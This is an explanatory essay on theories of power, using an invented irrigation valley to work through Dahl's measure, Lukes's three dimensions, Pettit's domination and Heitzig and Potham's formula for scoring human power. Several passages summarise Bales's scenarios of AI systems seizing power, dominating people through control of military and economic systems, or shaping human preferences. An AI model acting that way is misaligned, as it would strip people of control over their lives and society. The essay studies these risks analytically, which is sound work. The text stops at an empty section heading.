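# Conceptions of Power and How Human Influence over Society Can Be Lost

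## What do people mean by power?

In social and political theory, power is the capacity to bring about significant effects, whether by changing something or by keeping it from changing. This wording follows the sociologist Steven Lukes (2005), who in *Power* starts from John Locke's description of having power as being "able to make, or able to receive, any change", and adds the ability to resist change when circumstances push for it. Lukes applies the word only to agents, which can be individuals or groups whose members can coordinate well enough to act, such as states, trade unions or clubs.

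This definition covers a president, a farmer with a tractor and a crowd on strike, so theorists usually split power into three senses. "Power over" is the ability to get others to do, accept or want what they otherwise would not. It need not harm anyone. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses an example from the feminist theorist Amy Allen, a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. "Power to" is the capacity to bring about outcomes one might want, whether or not one uses it. A castaway alone on an island has some of it if he can fish and build a shelter, even though he has power over nobody. "Power with" is the ability people have only as a group that acts together, such as a choir's ability to sing in four parts. According to Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* (2015), the phrase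 seems to go back to a 1925 paper by Mary Follett.

A single situation often involves all three kinds of power. When union members act together, for example, they gain some power over their employer and become better able to pay their rent. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, which adopts Allen's division, treats the three as facets that presuppose one another.

Still, a society can lose one of these and keep another, so the claim that humans may lose power because of AI is unclear. Bales mentions several things it could mean. A group of people might use AI systems to seize power from everyone else, which would leave some humans with more power than before. AI might spread into so many activities that people struggle to understand the world they live in, let alone shape it, without anyone seizing power. Or AI systems might themselves take power from humanity. Evidence for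 one of these possibilities is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### An invented example

Suppose a hundred households farm a dry valley and share one irrigation canal. They keep it open together by digging out the silt and mending the banks, which no household could do alone. A warden controls the gates and can cut off any household's water. Otherwise, each household grows what it likes.

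The warden's control of the gates is "power over" the households, because a family that fears a dry field will do things it would otherwise refuse. A household's choice between beans and melons is an example of "power to", and the open canal is an example of "power with".

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. In a drought, every household can grow less even though nobody has gained control over anyone else. Lukes warns against the "paranoid fallacy" of assuming that when people lack power, powerful people must have arranged it. Conversely, in a wet year under a strict new warden, households can grow more even as the warden controls them more tightly.

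The gains and losses also add up differently. *Commoning the governance*, a review of research on how people manage shared resources, describes power over as a zero-sum game, in which more for some means less for others. This fits the warden, since each threat means some household can no longer count on its harvest. But when one more household joins the digging, its neighbours give nothing up and the canal runs better for all of them.

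### Having power, using it and owning the means

Even if the warden goes thirty years without closing a gate, on Lukes's account the warden has had power the whole time, because power is a capacity that someone can have without using. The households may well have responded to this power by keeping their complaints quiet and greeting the warden politely. Someone who only counted gate closures would wrongly conclude that the households had no reason to fear the warden.

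Lukes calls this mistake the "exercise fallacy" and attributes it to the political scientist Robert Dahl and others who equated power with winning observable decisions. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, on whom Lukes draws, traced the same mistake to David Hume, who thought the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous. What people do is good evidence of what they can do, but the capacity itself consists in what would happen under conditions that may never arise, so claims about it are always partly conjecture.

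Using power need not be conscious or intentional either, as Hayward and Lukes (2012) both argue in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a published exchange. Lukes gives the example of a drug company that markets a dangerous medicine without knowing of the danger. He argues that the company still exercises power over the public because it could have found out. Cigarette makers did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful, because they could not have found out by checking.

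The political theorist Iris Marion Young held that power is a relation between people that exists only in action, and so cannot lie idle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). She objected to the view that power is a kind of stuff that individuals own in larger or smaller amounts. That objection seems right, because the warden's power depends on the households and the gates as much as on the warden. But the relation exists in the quiet years too, as every household knows, so a description of the valley that left it out would be incomplete.

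It can be hard to tell whether people are losing power, because an unused capacity can fade without any noticeable event. If the households stopped digging together for ten years, they might not find out whether they still could until the next flood.

Another mistake is to identify power with the things that often give it, such as money, weapons or office. Lukes, again following Kenny, calls this the "vehicle fallacy". His example is the United States, whose military superiority in Vietnam and postwar Iraq did not amount to power there. The warden's key likewise gives power only while the households cannot dig around the gate and would rather obey than throw the warden out. Lukes adds that to judge officials' power, one needs to know both their formal powers and what they can actually do, given their situation and character.

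The political scientist Keith Dowding replies that equating power with resources need not be a fallacy, depending on how one measures the resources. The reply has some force. A sack of money gives its owner a lot of power among people who have none and will sell what they own, but little among people who are rich or will not sell. A measurement that includes such facts will track power much better than a count of the money. But it then covers other people's holdings and wishes as well, and leaving those out was more or less the original objection to equating power with resources.

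Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that for power to explain events in general, it would have to be a stable capacity that works in much the same way across many social settings. Theorists have tried to ground such a capacity in the ability to use force, in access to resources and in collective acceptance, but Menge finds that none of these succeeds. If this is correct, knowing who owns what, or even who has the soldiers, is not enough to determine who has power, because it also depends on the circumstances of each case.

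Writers on AI often use "power" in the resource sense. Bales follows others writing on AI takeover in using it for whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", such as money and versatile technologies. AI systems could gain a good deal of power in that sense without people losing any of theirs. Bales points out that the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it needs a separate argument, and that this step has received comparatively little attention.

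### Why theorists call the concept contested

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested" concepts, whose proper use people dispute endlessly. Gallie's examples did not include power, as Parietti notes, but Lukes put it in the class and many have followed.

Lukes considers several less dramatic explanations for the disagreement. The word "power" may have several meanings. It may resemble "game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a word whose uses overlap without all sharing any one feature. Or each use may belong to its own practice, so that searching for a single concept is a mistake. Lukes thinks all of these explanations are partly right, but that they don't account for cases where reasonable people agree on the facts yet disagree about where power lies because their moral and political views differ.

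Housing in older American cities is such a case, which Hayward and Lukes debate at length. Both accept that poor people and members of racially oppressed groups lack decent, affordable homes. Lukes attributes power to the landlords who discriminate, and to the officials and politicians who could make a difference but don't, because he holds them responsible. He attributes the rest to structure, the unplanned result of countless renters, buyers and lenders pursuing their own interests, which he does not count as power. Hayward objects that people made these constraints and could change them, and that a student of power who looks only for responsible agents will leave out some of the worst limits on freedom because nobody in particular imposed them.

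The same question arises whenever people lose influence and no one in particular is to blame. If many separate decisions to adopt AI together limit what people can do, then in Lukes's usage those people are under someone's power only if identifiable agents, alone or in alliance, could have prevented this. In Hayward's usage, we can speak of power in either case. Both could agree that those people have become less able to get what they want, so we can make claims about "power to" without settling this dispute.

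Some philosophers deny that power is an essentially contested concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Peter Morriss among them. Morriss thinks that people often only appear to disagree, because they want different things from the word. For example, an intelligence agency studying a country needs different facts from a democrat who worries about how that country treats its citizens. *The journey of power in international theory*, a survey of thinking about power since the Second World War, similarly concludes that there cannot be one concept of power because people use it for different purposes.

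Morriss sorts the purposes into practical, moral and evaluative ones, and all three arise in the valley. A farmer deciding whether to plant a thirsty crop wants to know what the warden might do. After a field has died, the neighbours want to know whom to blame. A visitor judging the valley as a place to live asks how far its people are free from the power of others and how far they can meet their own needs. Morriss insists that these two questions can have different answers.

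Theorists also disagree about which sense comes first. Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* (2023) describes one camp that reduces all social power to "power over" others and another that starts from the "power to" bring about outcomes. Lukes moved from the first camp to the second. In 1974 he argued against defining power as "power to" because this hid the conflict that makes power worth studying, but by 2005 he treated "power over" as one variety of "power to". Parietti agrees that any power over someone must be a power to do something, but argues that the usual definitions are circular. Saying that people have power if they can get others to obey amounts to saying that they have power if they have the power to get others to obey, because "can" already means "has the power to". Parietti avoids this by treating power as a form of possibility, as opposed to necessity. On this view, people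 have power where things could go otherwise and it is open to them to act on that.

A few writers would abandon the concept of power. The organisation theorist James March called it "a disappointing concept" that gives little help in modelling how societies choose, and the sociologist Bruno Latour proposed dropping it because it names the obedience that needs explaining without explaining it. Parietti partly agrees, arguing that a social science concerned only with causes could manage without the concept, but that people who have to decide what to do need it, because they need to know what they can do and what others might do in return.

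### Why the question has become practical

The agents in this literature are people and organisations made up of people. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do work that until recently only people could do, so they affect what people can bring about and who needs whom. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. At the start of 2026, the best model on METR's software tests succeeded about half the time at tasks of around five hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published new results in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The strongest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months,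 according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). They are weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The leading laboratories also use AI to build AI. A METR team spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which does not mean that AI does 80% of the work.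 Outsiders cannot retrace most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

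## When does one person or group have power over another?

Checking whether an AI company or an AI system is gaining power over other people requires knowing what counts as having it. The classic definition, by the sociologist Max Weber, is that power is the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will "despite resistance" (as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This makes power a matter of degree, but it gives no method for finding the probability.

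In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He imagined a man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight on.

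### Dahl's measure

Dahl turned this idea into a subtraction. Let p1 be the probability that B does x if A takes a certain action, and p2 the probability that B does x if A does not take it. The amount of A's power, which Dahl calls M after the German word *Macht*, is then

M = p1 − p2

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks Jones to read it, the chance is still 1%, so M, the change in probability, is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones in the course, the chance rises to 99%, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do something B would never otherwise do. M can also be negative. If a son would have stayed home, but his father's requests to stay and mow the lawn always send him off swimming, the father affects what his son does, but not in the way the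 father wants.

M therefore depends on the means and the response as well as on the two people. The same teacher may have no power over Jones's holiday reading when simply asking, but a great deal when threatening to fail Jones. Dahl calls the teacher's right to fail students the "base" of this power, while the sociologist Richard Emerson would have looked at how much Jones needs the grade.

This makes it hard to say who has more power overall. Dahl could get ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon. The police in New Haven, Connecticut, could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought it impossible to say whether he or the police had more power without treating the two groups of students, and what they did, as comparable. Likewise, a claim that a technology company is now more powerful than a government means little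 until someone specifies over whom and in what matters.

Researchers can also get the direction of influence wrong. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of who had worked for or against each bill before the vote, so they used each senator's own vote as a stand-in. Dahl saw that this created what he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator with no influence who merely guesses which side will win and votes with it would rank near the top.

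The definition also fails when people obey in advance. Suppose a household in the previous section's irrigated valley keeps its complaints to itself 95% of the time, whether the warden makes threats or says nothing, because it knows what the warden wants. M is then zero, although the household is plainly afraid of the warden. According to David Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl changed the definition in 1976 partly for this reason, following the work of his student Jack Nagel. The new version compares what B does when A has different preferences, whether or not A acts on them. If the household would stay silent only 30% of the time under a warden who welcomed complaints, the difference is 0.65, so the warden has power under the new definition.

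### Who ran New Haven?

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl asked who actually governs a city like New Haven, where nearly every adult may vote but wealth is very unequal. The city's fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 of its taxpayers, held nearly a third of its real estate by assessed value. Earlier studies of Muncie and Atlanta had concluded that a business elite ran those cities. According to this hypothesis, a few wealthy private citizens settle policy in their clubs and homes, and the elected officials carry it out.

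Dahl tested this by finding out who had successfully proposed or blocked policies in urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. If one elite ruled the city, the same people should have prevailed in all three areas. Only a few people had much direct influence in each area, but they were mostly different people in each. Dahl concluded that "An elite no longer rules New Haven". Until about 1840, a small group of patrician families had held the wealth, the social standing and the public offices all at once. By the 1950s, different people held each of these, a pattern Dahl called "dispersed inequalities". Ordinary voters had little direct influence, but politicians constantly kept voters' likely reactions in mind.

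Dahl also noted that none of the fifty prominent citizens his team interviewed had hinted at a secret ruling group, but members of such a group would have been unlikely to reveal it. His better argument was that scholars who had reported hidden rule by business in other cities had not found it very hard to uncover.

The sociologist William Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, reanalysed the city using Dahl's own interview transcripts and reached a different conclusion. Dahl had compared 231 families who attended a debutante ball with 238 leading business people and property owners, and found only 24 people in both groups. Domhoff instead defined the upper class by membership of three social clubs, which gave about 1,350 families. Of 319 directors and law partners in the city's business network, 56% belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 directors of the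 largest bank. A longer list naturally produces more overlap, but these families were less than 1% of the local population, so the length of the list cannot explain much of the result.

This shows that the business leaders knew one another, but not that they got what they wanted. In the transcripts, Harold Grabino, who worked for the city's redevelopment agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done in New Haven without the largest bank's support. His remark is more relevant to whether the business leaders got their way, though it is only one official's opinion. If Grabino was right, a count of successful and defeated proposals could easily have missed the bank's power, because few people would have bothered to propose something the bank was going to stop.

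### Keeping matters off the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this objection in their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power". They argued that Dahl had studied who wins a city's arguments but had neglected the power to decide which arguments take place. They called the use of this second power "nondecision-making". The powerful can confine politics to issues that don't threaten them by manipulating a community's procedures, institutions and values, so that some grievances are never heard.

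The best-known example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in American cities, including Gary, Indiana. Gary's steelworkers breathed filthy air, but for a long time the city's politicians hardly addressed the pollution. Crenson argued that the dominant steel company barely needed to act because its reputation discouraged people from raising the issue. A researcher who reviewed the city's decisions would have found no defeated proposal to count as evidence of the company's power.

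Baldwin argues that Bachrach and Baratz's criticism does not refute Dahl's 1957 definition, which applies to any response, including leaving an issue alone. They were attacking one of six ways in which *Who Governs?* measured influence, and they never cited the 1957 article. Baldwin adds that Dahl once worked out how to distinguish some 14,000 types of influence, which makes it odd that textbooks call his view one-dimensional. Lukes concedes that the definition covers control of the agenda, but replies that it is too broad to help a researcher decide where to look. Both seem right, because the criticism does not refute the definition, but someone who applies it by counting proposals will still miss a good deal of influence.

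A more practical worry is that nondecisions are hard to attribute to anyone. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes the term for covering both covert control and the general bias of a political system. A council chairman who quietly keeps a petition off the agenda exercises covert control. An old rule that only property owners may petition excludes the same people, but perhaps nobody now on the council helped make it.

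### Shaping what people want

Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz had not gone far enough, because they still looked for a suppressed grievance. In *Power* he asked whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power to get others to have the desires" one wants them to have (quoted in Social Theory Applied, *social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension*, 2013). This is Lukes's third dimension of power, and those who can exercise it have no need for the first two, winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda.

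Suppose the warden's family also runs the valley's only school. For three generations it has taught children that the canal was a gift from the warden's ancestors and that asking for more water is ungrateful. The households now ask for nothing and sincerely say they are content. Their real interests still conflict with the warden's, though nobody in the valley feels it. Lukes would call this a "latent conflict", which Understanding Society's *Lukes on power* (2010) presents as the central idea of the third dimension.

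AI systems could also have this kind of power. Bales mentions in a footnote that they might influence civilisation indirectly, by shaping human preferences and beliefs while people still made the decisions. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, his term for humans losing influence over civilisation's shape, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

### How could anyone tell real consent from the other kind?

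Power in the third dimension is hard to demonstrate because the evidence for what Dahl calls p2 is missing. Everyone can see that the households accept their share of the water. To show that the warden's power produced this acceptance, we would need to know what the households would have wanted if nobody had influenced their wants, which nobody has observed.

Sometimes there is a rough substitute, such as a similar valley without a warden's school, or a school that has passed into other hands. If otherwise similar people want more water as soon as they hear another account of the canal's history, that is evidence that the old account kept them from wanting more. It is far from proof, since the new teachers may also be shaping what people want, and old beliefs can outlive the people who taught them.

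In *Who Governs?*, Dahl says that leaders shape citizens' preferences as well as respond to them. He expected leaders to shape preferences more effectively when they all agree and citizens depend on them for information. When leaders disagree and compete for support, citizens can hear other views, and one group can counter another's persuasion. This doesn't show whether power produced any particular belief, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of agreement when all the information comes from one source.

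Even a good guess at what people would want may not settle what is in their interest. Lukes also used the Gary case, assuming that nobody would choose to breathe poisoned air. Baldwin points out that Lukes repeatedly adds, in passing, the condition that cleaner air would not lead to job losses. If it would, some of the steelworkers may have known about the smoke and kept silent because they preferred to keep their wages, which would be an informed choice, though perhaps a grim one. The company could still have had power over them, because it may have made their jobs depend on the smoke. But that would be power over their options, and we would not need to suppose that anyone had manipulated their thinking.

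In 1974, Lukes held that A exercises power over B only when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. By 2005 he accepted that this was a mistake, since teaching, parenting and seat-belt laws can all involve power that benefits the people under it. He also accepted that people have many interests, some of which conflict. These concessions make his theory more believable but harder to apply, because an observer can no longer infer power just because people tolerate something that is bad for them in one respect.

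The political scientist James C. Scott doubted that the powerful control minds as often as such theories suggest. He studied slaves, serfs, untouchables, peasants and prisoners. He distinguished the "public transcript", how people behave in front of those with power over them, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. Scott's claim, as Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts* summarises it, is that people pretend to go along with the ruling ideas to stay safe. The households might praise the warden at the gate and mock him at supper. According to Understanding Society's *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), Scott saw the hidden transcript as an open-eyed appraisal of domination, which conflicts with the Marxist idea that dominated groups come to share their rulers' values.

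If Scott is right, the warden has less power in Lukes's third sense than it appears, but just as much in Dahl's, because fear still makes the households do what they otherwise would not. Scott's point is also a reason to distrust surveys and interviews in places where a frank answer could be risky. But it doesn't show that sincere acceptance is generally rare. The groups he studied mostly lived under harsh and obvious domination, where we would expect people to privately disbelieve the official story. Some of his material is also literary, including a scene in which George Eliot's Mrs. Poyser confronts the squire. The scene illustrates the idea vividly but is little evidence of how common such hidden dissent was.

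The political theorist Jon Elster described a third possibility, in which people's acceptance is sincere but nobody instilled it in them. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster thought that people often do the same, unconsciously lowering their wishes to what seems possible. He called these wishes adaptive preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a serious case among some women in India, who depended heavily on men, often faced violence at home and had few of the opportunities men had to learn skills. Yet they could regard all this as normal and not feel wronged.

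Power can cause this kind of adaptation without persuasion. If a warden cuts off the water every summer for twenty years, the households may come to say they never much liked melons. A drought could have the same effect, though nobody would be to blame. Each explanation also suggests a different remedy. If someone has misled the households, telling them the truth may help. If they have been pretending, they already know the truth and need protection from reprisals. If their wishes have adapted, they may not want more until they can have it.

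These accounts assume that people already have wishes before others exercise power over them. The philosopher Michel Foucault thought that power also helps to make people who they are. Schools, clinics and prisons hold people to norms of what is healthy, sane or proper, and people learn to watch and correct themselves. His most famous illustration is the Panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching at any moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two strands in Foucault's work, one in which some people exercise power over others and another in which power is a web of relations that forms the people in it. Dahl's measure can be applied to the first. In the second, there may be no A who exercises power and no way to tell what B would have wanted without the norms, because B would have been a different person without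 them. The second strand may well describe much of social life, but it gives little help in deciding whether one group has gained power over another.

### When power over becomes domination

M would be high for both the basketball coach in Amy Allen's example and a gangster who decides which shops pay for protection. Most people would say that only the gangster dominates anyone. In Bales's usage, domination is illegitimate power over someone, and the coach's power is legitimate because the players consent to it and benefit from it.

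Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests it matters whether its holder could use it against the interests of those under it, or without responding to those interests. This idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to take the other's interests into account. Pettit holds that having this ability is enough. Suppose Jones's teacher can fail him for any reason, with no appeal. Then the teacher dominates Jones even if he never threatens him, or only threatens to fail him unless he reads a worthwhile book. If the book is on the syllabus and the department would overturn an unfair mark, the same threat might still give M = 0.98, but it would no longer be arbitrary.

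Domination can exist without a ruling elite. Iris Marion Young argued that power in modern industrial societies is widely dispersed, yet domination is pervasive. Dahl could therefore have been right that no single elite ruled New Haven, even if many of its tenants and workers lived at the mercy of a particular landlord or boss.

Pettit's definition matters a great deal for claims about AI, because it implies that AI systems could dominate people without ever giving an order. Bales considers a future in which very capable AI systems are numerous, run crucial military and economic systems, and have thereby gained wealth and political power. They could then plausibly control people if they wished, without having to care about people's interests, and so would dominate them in Pettit's sense. Bales thinks this is fairly clear given the assumptions, though he allows that AI systems might build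 institutions that restrain one another. He spends more effort on whether AI systems would actively use such power, and notes that some people would deny that unused power disempowers anyone. Whether living under a kind master is bad is a further question. In the valley, replacing the warden with a kinder one would not end the domination as Pettit defines it, but a rule that let the households dismiss any warden who ignored their interests could, even if they never had to use it.

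## What is power to act, and can it be measured?

Freedom from other people's power does not by itself enable anyone to do much. Nobody has power over the castaway on his island, but he will starve without the "power to" catch fish.

The best-known early definition comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan* (1651), that a person's power is "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The good is "apparent" because it only has to seem good to the person who wants it. Some of these means are natural, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Others, such as riches, reputation and friends, are instrumental, because people acquire them and then use them to acquire more. Hobbes therefore compared the growth of power to the motion of a heavy body, which moves faster the further it travels.

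Abizadeh points out that Hobbes had defined power differently in 1640, as the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If everyone's means doubled, everyone would become more powerful by the 1651 definition, but nobody would by the 1640 definition, since nobody would have gained on anyone else. A promise that AI will make everybody more powerful can therefore only be true in the 1651 sense.

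The political theorist Hanna Pitkin noted that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean to be able, and concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Peter Morriss defined power more exactly as the capacity to effect outcomes. To effect something is to bring it about, while to affect something is only to make some difference to it. In Dahl's example, the son always goes swimming when his father asks him to mow the lawn, so the father affects his son but cannot effect a mown lawn.

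### Ability and ableness

Suppose a household in the irrigated valley knows how to grow melons, but the warden has shut its gate for the summer. It is unclear whether we should say the household can grow melons. In Morriss's terms, it has the *ability*, because it could grow them if conditions were right, but it lacks the *ableness*, because it cannot grow them as things stand.

Any number of households can have the same ability without limiting one another, but ableness is sometimes competitive. If the canal carries enough water for ten melon fields, each household that plants one leaves less water for the rest, so adding up what each could do separately overstates what all the households in the valley can do at once.

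The distinction also matters for what AI might do to people. If they forget how to do a task because AI has long done it for them, they lose the ability and would have to relearn the task. If they still know how but someone else controls the land or machines they need, they lose ableness, which training cannot restore.

The economist Amartya Sen similarly proposed judging how well people are doing by their *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, instead of by their income or satisfaction. Two people with the same bicycle have different capabilities if only one of them can ride it. Somebody who fasts and somebody who has no food both go hungry, but only the one who is fasting could eat. Dowding argues that Sen's capabilities are reducible to individual power, and that measuring them correctly requires Morriss's distinction. This seems mostly right, since a capability depends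 on both skill and circumstances, as ableness does. But Sen was interested in lives that people have reason to value, while Morriss's outcomes can be trivial. Bales's incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, is closer to Sen's idea.

### Is power over one kind of power to?

Amy Allen and the later Lukes think power over people is a kind of power to act. The best argument for this is that we can restate any claim about power over people as a claim about outcomes. For example, a warden's power over households consists in his ability to get them to pay, keep quiet, or vote a certain way. If he couldn't get them to do anything of the kind, we would deny that he had power over them.

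Abizadeh agrees and explains the opposite mistake, the belief that all social power is power over someone. He thinks theorists since Weber have confused power over people with the ability to succeed despite resistance, and have then assumed that all social power requires this ability. But people do a great deal with other people's help. He defines a person's social power as the capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about certain outcomes with the help of some people and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. A household that sells its melons with a carrier's help has social power even if nobody tries to stop it.

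Pitkin and the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg hold that "power to" and "power over" have different meanings, and that merging them is a mistake. In a passage that appears in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013), Pitkin argues that we build up a concept from its characteristic uses, and that these two expressions are used differently. Someone can have the power to accomplish a thing alone, and that power "is not relational at all", whereas power over always involves another person. The restatement in terms of outcomes also hides a difference between the outcomes themselves. The warden may be able to bring about both "the canal is full" and "the neighbours are silent", but only the second consists in other people's conduct, which they might have a right to decide for themselves.

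Defenders of the reduction can reply that they are free to mark which outcomes involve ruling somebody. I think this reply succeeds if they do mark them, because anyone who only counts outcomes will treat a warden who learns to silence the neighbours the same as one who learns to grow a new crop.

The political theorist Pamela Pansardi argued that "power to", like "power over", is a matter of social relations. A household can sell melons only if there are buyers and carriers and nobody blocks the road. Pansardi therefore treated the two senses as aspects of a single concept of social power. Because her definition already covers what people can do under actual conditions, she proposed dropping the word "ableness". Morriss replied that our dependence on one another is a fact about how we live and does not change the concept of power as an ability. Judging by the example of the castaway, he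 seems right about the concept. But Pansardi's point matters for measuring power, because we cannot work out what a household can do without predicting what other people will do.

### Turning power into a number

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built a measure that includes such predictions. They want AI systems to aim to increase people's power instead of guessing what people want, so the AI needs a way to score how much power people have. Researchers had previously used "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as the amount of information that can pass from someone's actions to the resulting state of the world. Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment is hard to compute and does not explicitly account for goals.

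The calculation begins with a list of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have got what they wanted. The list must be wide enough that whatever happens fulfils at least one goal. The AI does not know or guess which goal the person actually has.

For each goal, the AI then estimates V, the chance that the goal comes about if the person pursues it. V describes ableness more than ability, because the estimate takes into account mistakes, habits, social norms, what other people will probably do and what the AI itself will do.

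The person's power, W, combines these chances:

W = log₂(V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + V₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals that someone can attain reliably. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2. Two goals that someone can attain for certain then contribute 1² + 1² = 2, while four goals that each have a 50% chance contribute only 4 × ¼ = 1 in total. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, so a free choice between two goals counts as one bit and a free choice between four counts as two.

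Finally, the AI adds up the scores of everyone affected. If X is the sum inside the brackets for each person, the total is

U = −(1/X₁^ξ + 1/X₂^ξ + …)^η

Heitzig and Potham set ξ (xi) to 1. Someone with little power has a small X and so a large 1/X, which means the people with the least power lower the total the most. They set the exponent η (eta) slightly above 1 to discourage the AI from trading people's present power against their future power. η does not affect which of two situations at a single moment scores higher, so the example below uses η = 1.

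### A case with two farmers

Ada farms at the top of the canal and Ben at the bottom. Each might want to grow beans, melons, maize or cotton next year. Ada can grow any of them for certain. Ben can always grow beans. If he tries melons or maize, he succeeds half the time and otherwise falls back on beans. He never has enough water for cotton. Ben's X is the sum of his squared chances of success, 1² + (½)² + (½)² + 0² = 1.5, so his power is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. Ada's X is 4, so she has 2 bits. The total adds up −1/X for both farmers, which gives −(1/4 + 1/1.5), or about −0.92.

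| Situation | Ada's chances | Ben's chances | Ada's power (bits) | Ben's power (bits) | Total U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, ½, ½, 0 | 2.00 | 0.58 | −0.92 |
| The AI sends Ben some of Ada's water | 1, 1, ½, ½ | 1, 1, ½, 0 | 1.32 | 1.17 | −0.84 |
| Ben can grow only beans | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −1.25 |

If the AI controls the gates, it will send Ben some of Ada's water, even though this lowers their combined power from 2.58 to 2.49 bits. No gain to Ada can make up for Ben being able to grow only beans. Even if she could grow a thousand new crops, the total would be below −1, which is worse than now.

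Heitzig and Potham also ran a small simulation. A locked door separated a simulated human from part of a grid, and the robot treated every open square as a place the human might want to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. So an AI can learn to help in this way without knowing what the person wants. But the simulation had only one human and one obstacle, so it did not test how the robot would handle conflicts between people.

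They also derive how many options the AI would offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. They present this limit as an advantage over the older empowerment measure, under which more options are always better. The number is still rather high. Someone who picks correctly between two options 95% of the time has a β of about 3. With ζ = 2, the AI would offer them about 19 options, and they would pick the one they wanted only about 53% of the time. Raising ζ to 3 would halve the number of options and raise their success rate to about 70%.

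### What the 2026 paper adds

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) derives most of the formulas from axioms. One axiom requires that power goes up when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Another requires that delaying everything equally never changes which of two situations gives someone more power. Together with some more technical axioms, these force the formula to apply an exponent greater than 1 to each chance of success. The logarithm follows from requiring that a person's total power across two unconnected situations is the sum of their power in each.

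The axioms do not fix ζ at 2, but one argument for that value is that it makes the scale symmetrical between full control and pure chance. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes happens has log₂ k bits. If the k outcomes instead happen at random with equal chances, whatever the person does, the score is exactly −log₂ k when ζ is 2. The rule for calculating the chances has less support. The new version reduces them for each step that the person has to wait, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest form compatible with their axioms.

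A person loses their last choice when their options fall from two to one. Heitzig and Potham prove that if ξ is 1, no gain to one other person who also had two options can make up for this loss, but gains to two other people can. Suppose three farmers can each choose between two crops, for a total of −1.5. If the AI leaves one farmer with a single crop and lets the others choose among five each, the total rises to −(1 + 1/5 + 1/5) = −1.4. To rule out such trades among eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33. They worry that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but for a large society a ξ of 1 looks too weak to guarantee anyone's last choice.

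### Unwanted incentives

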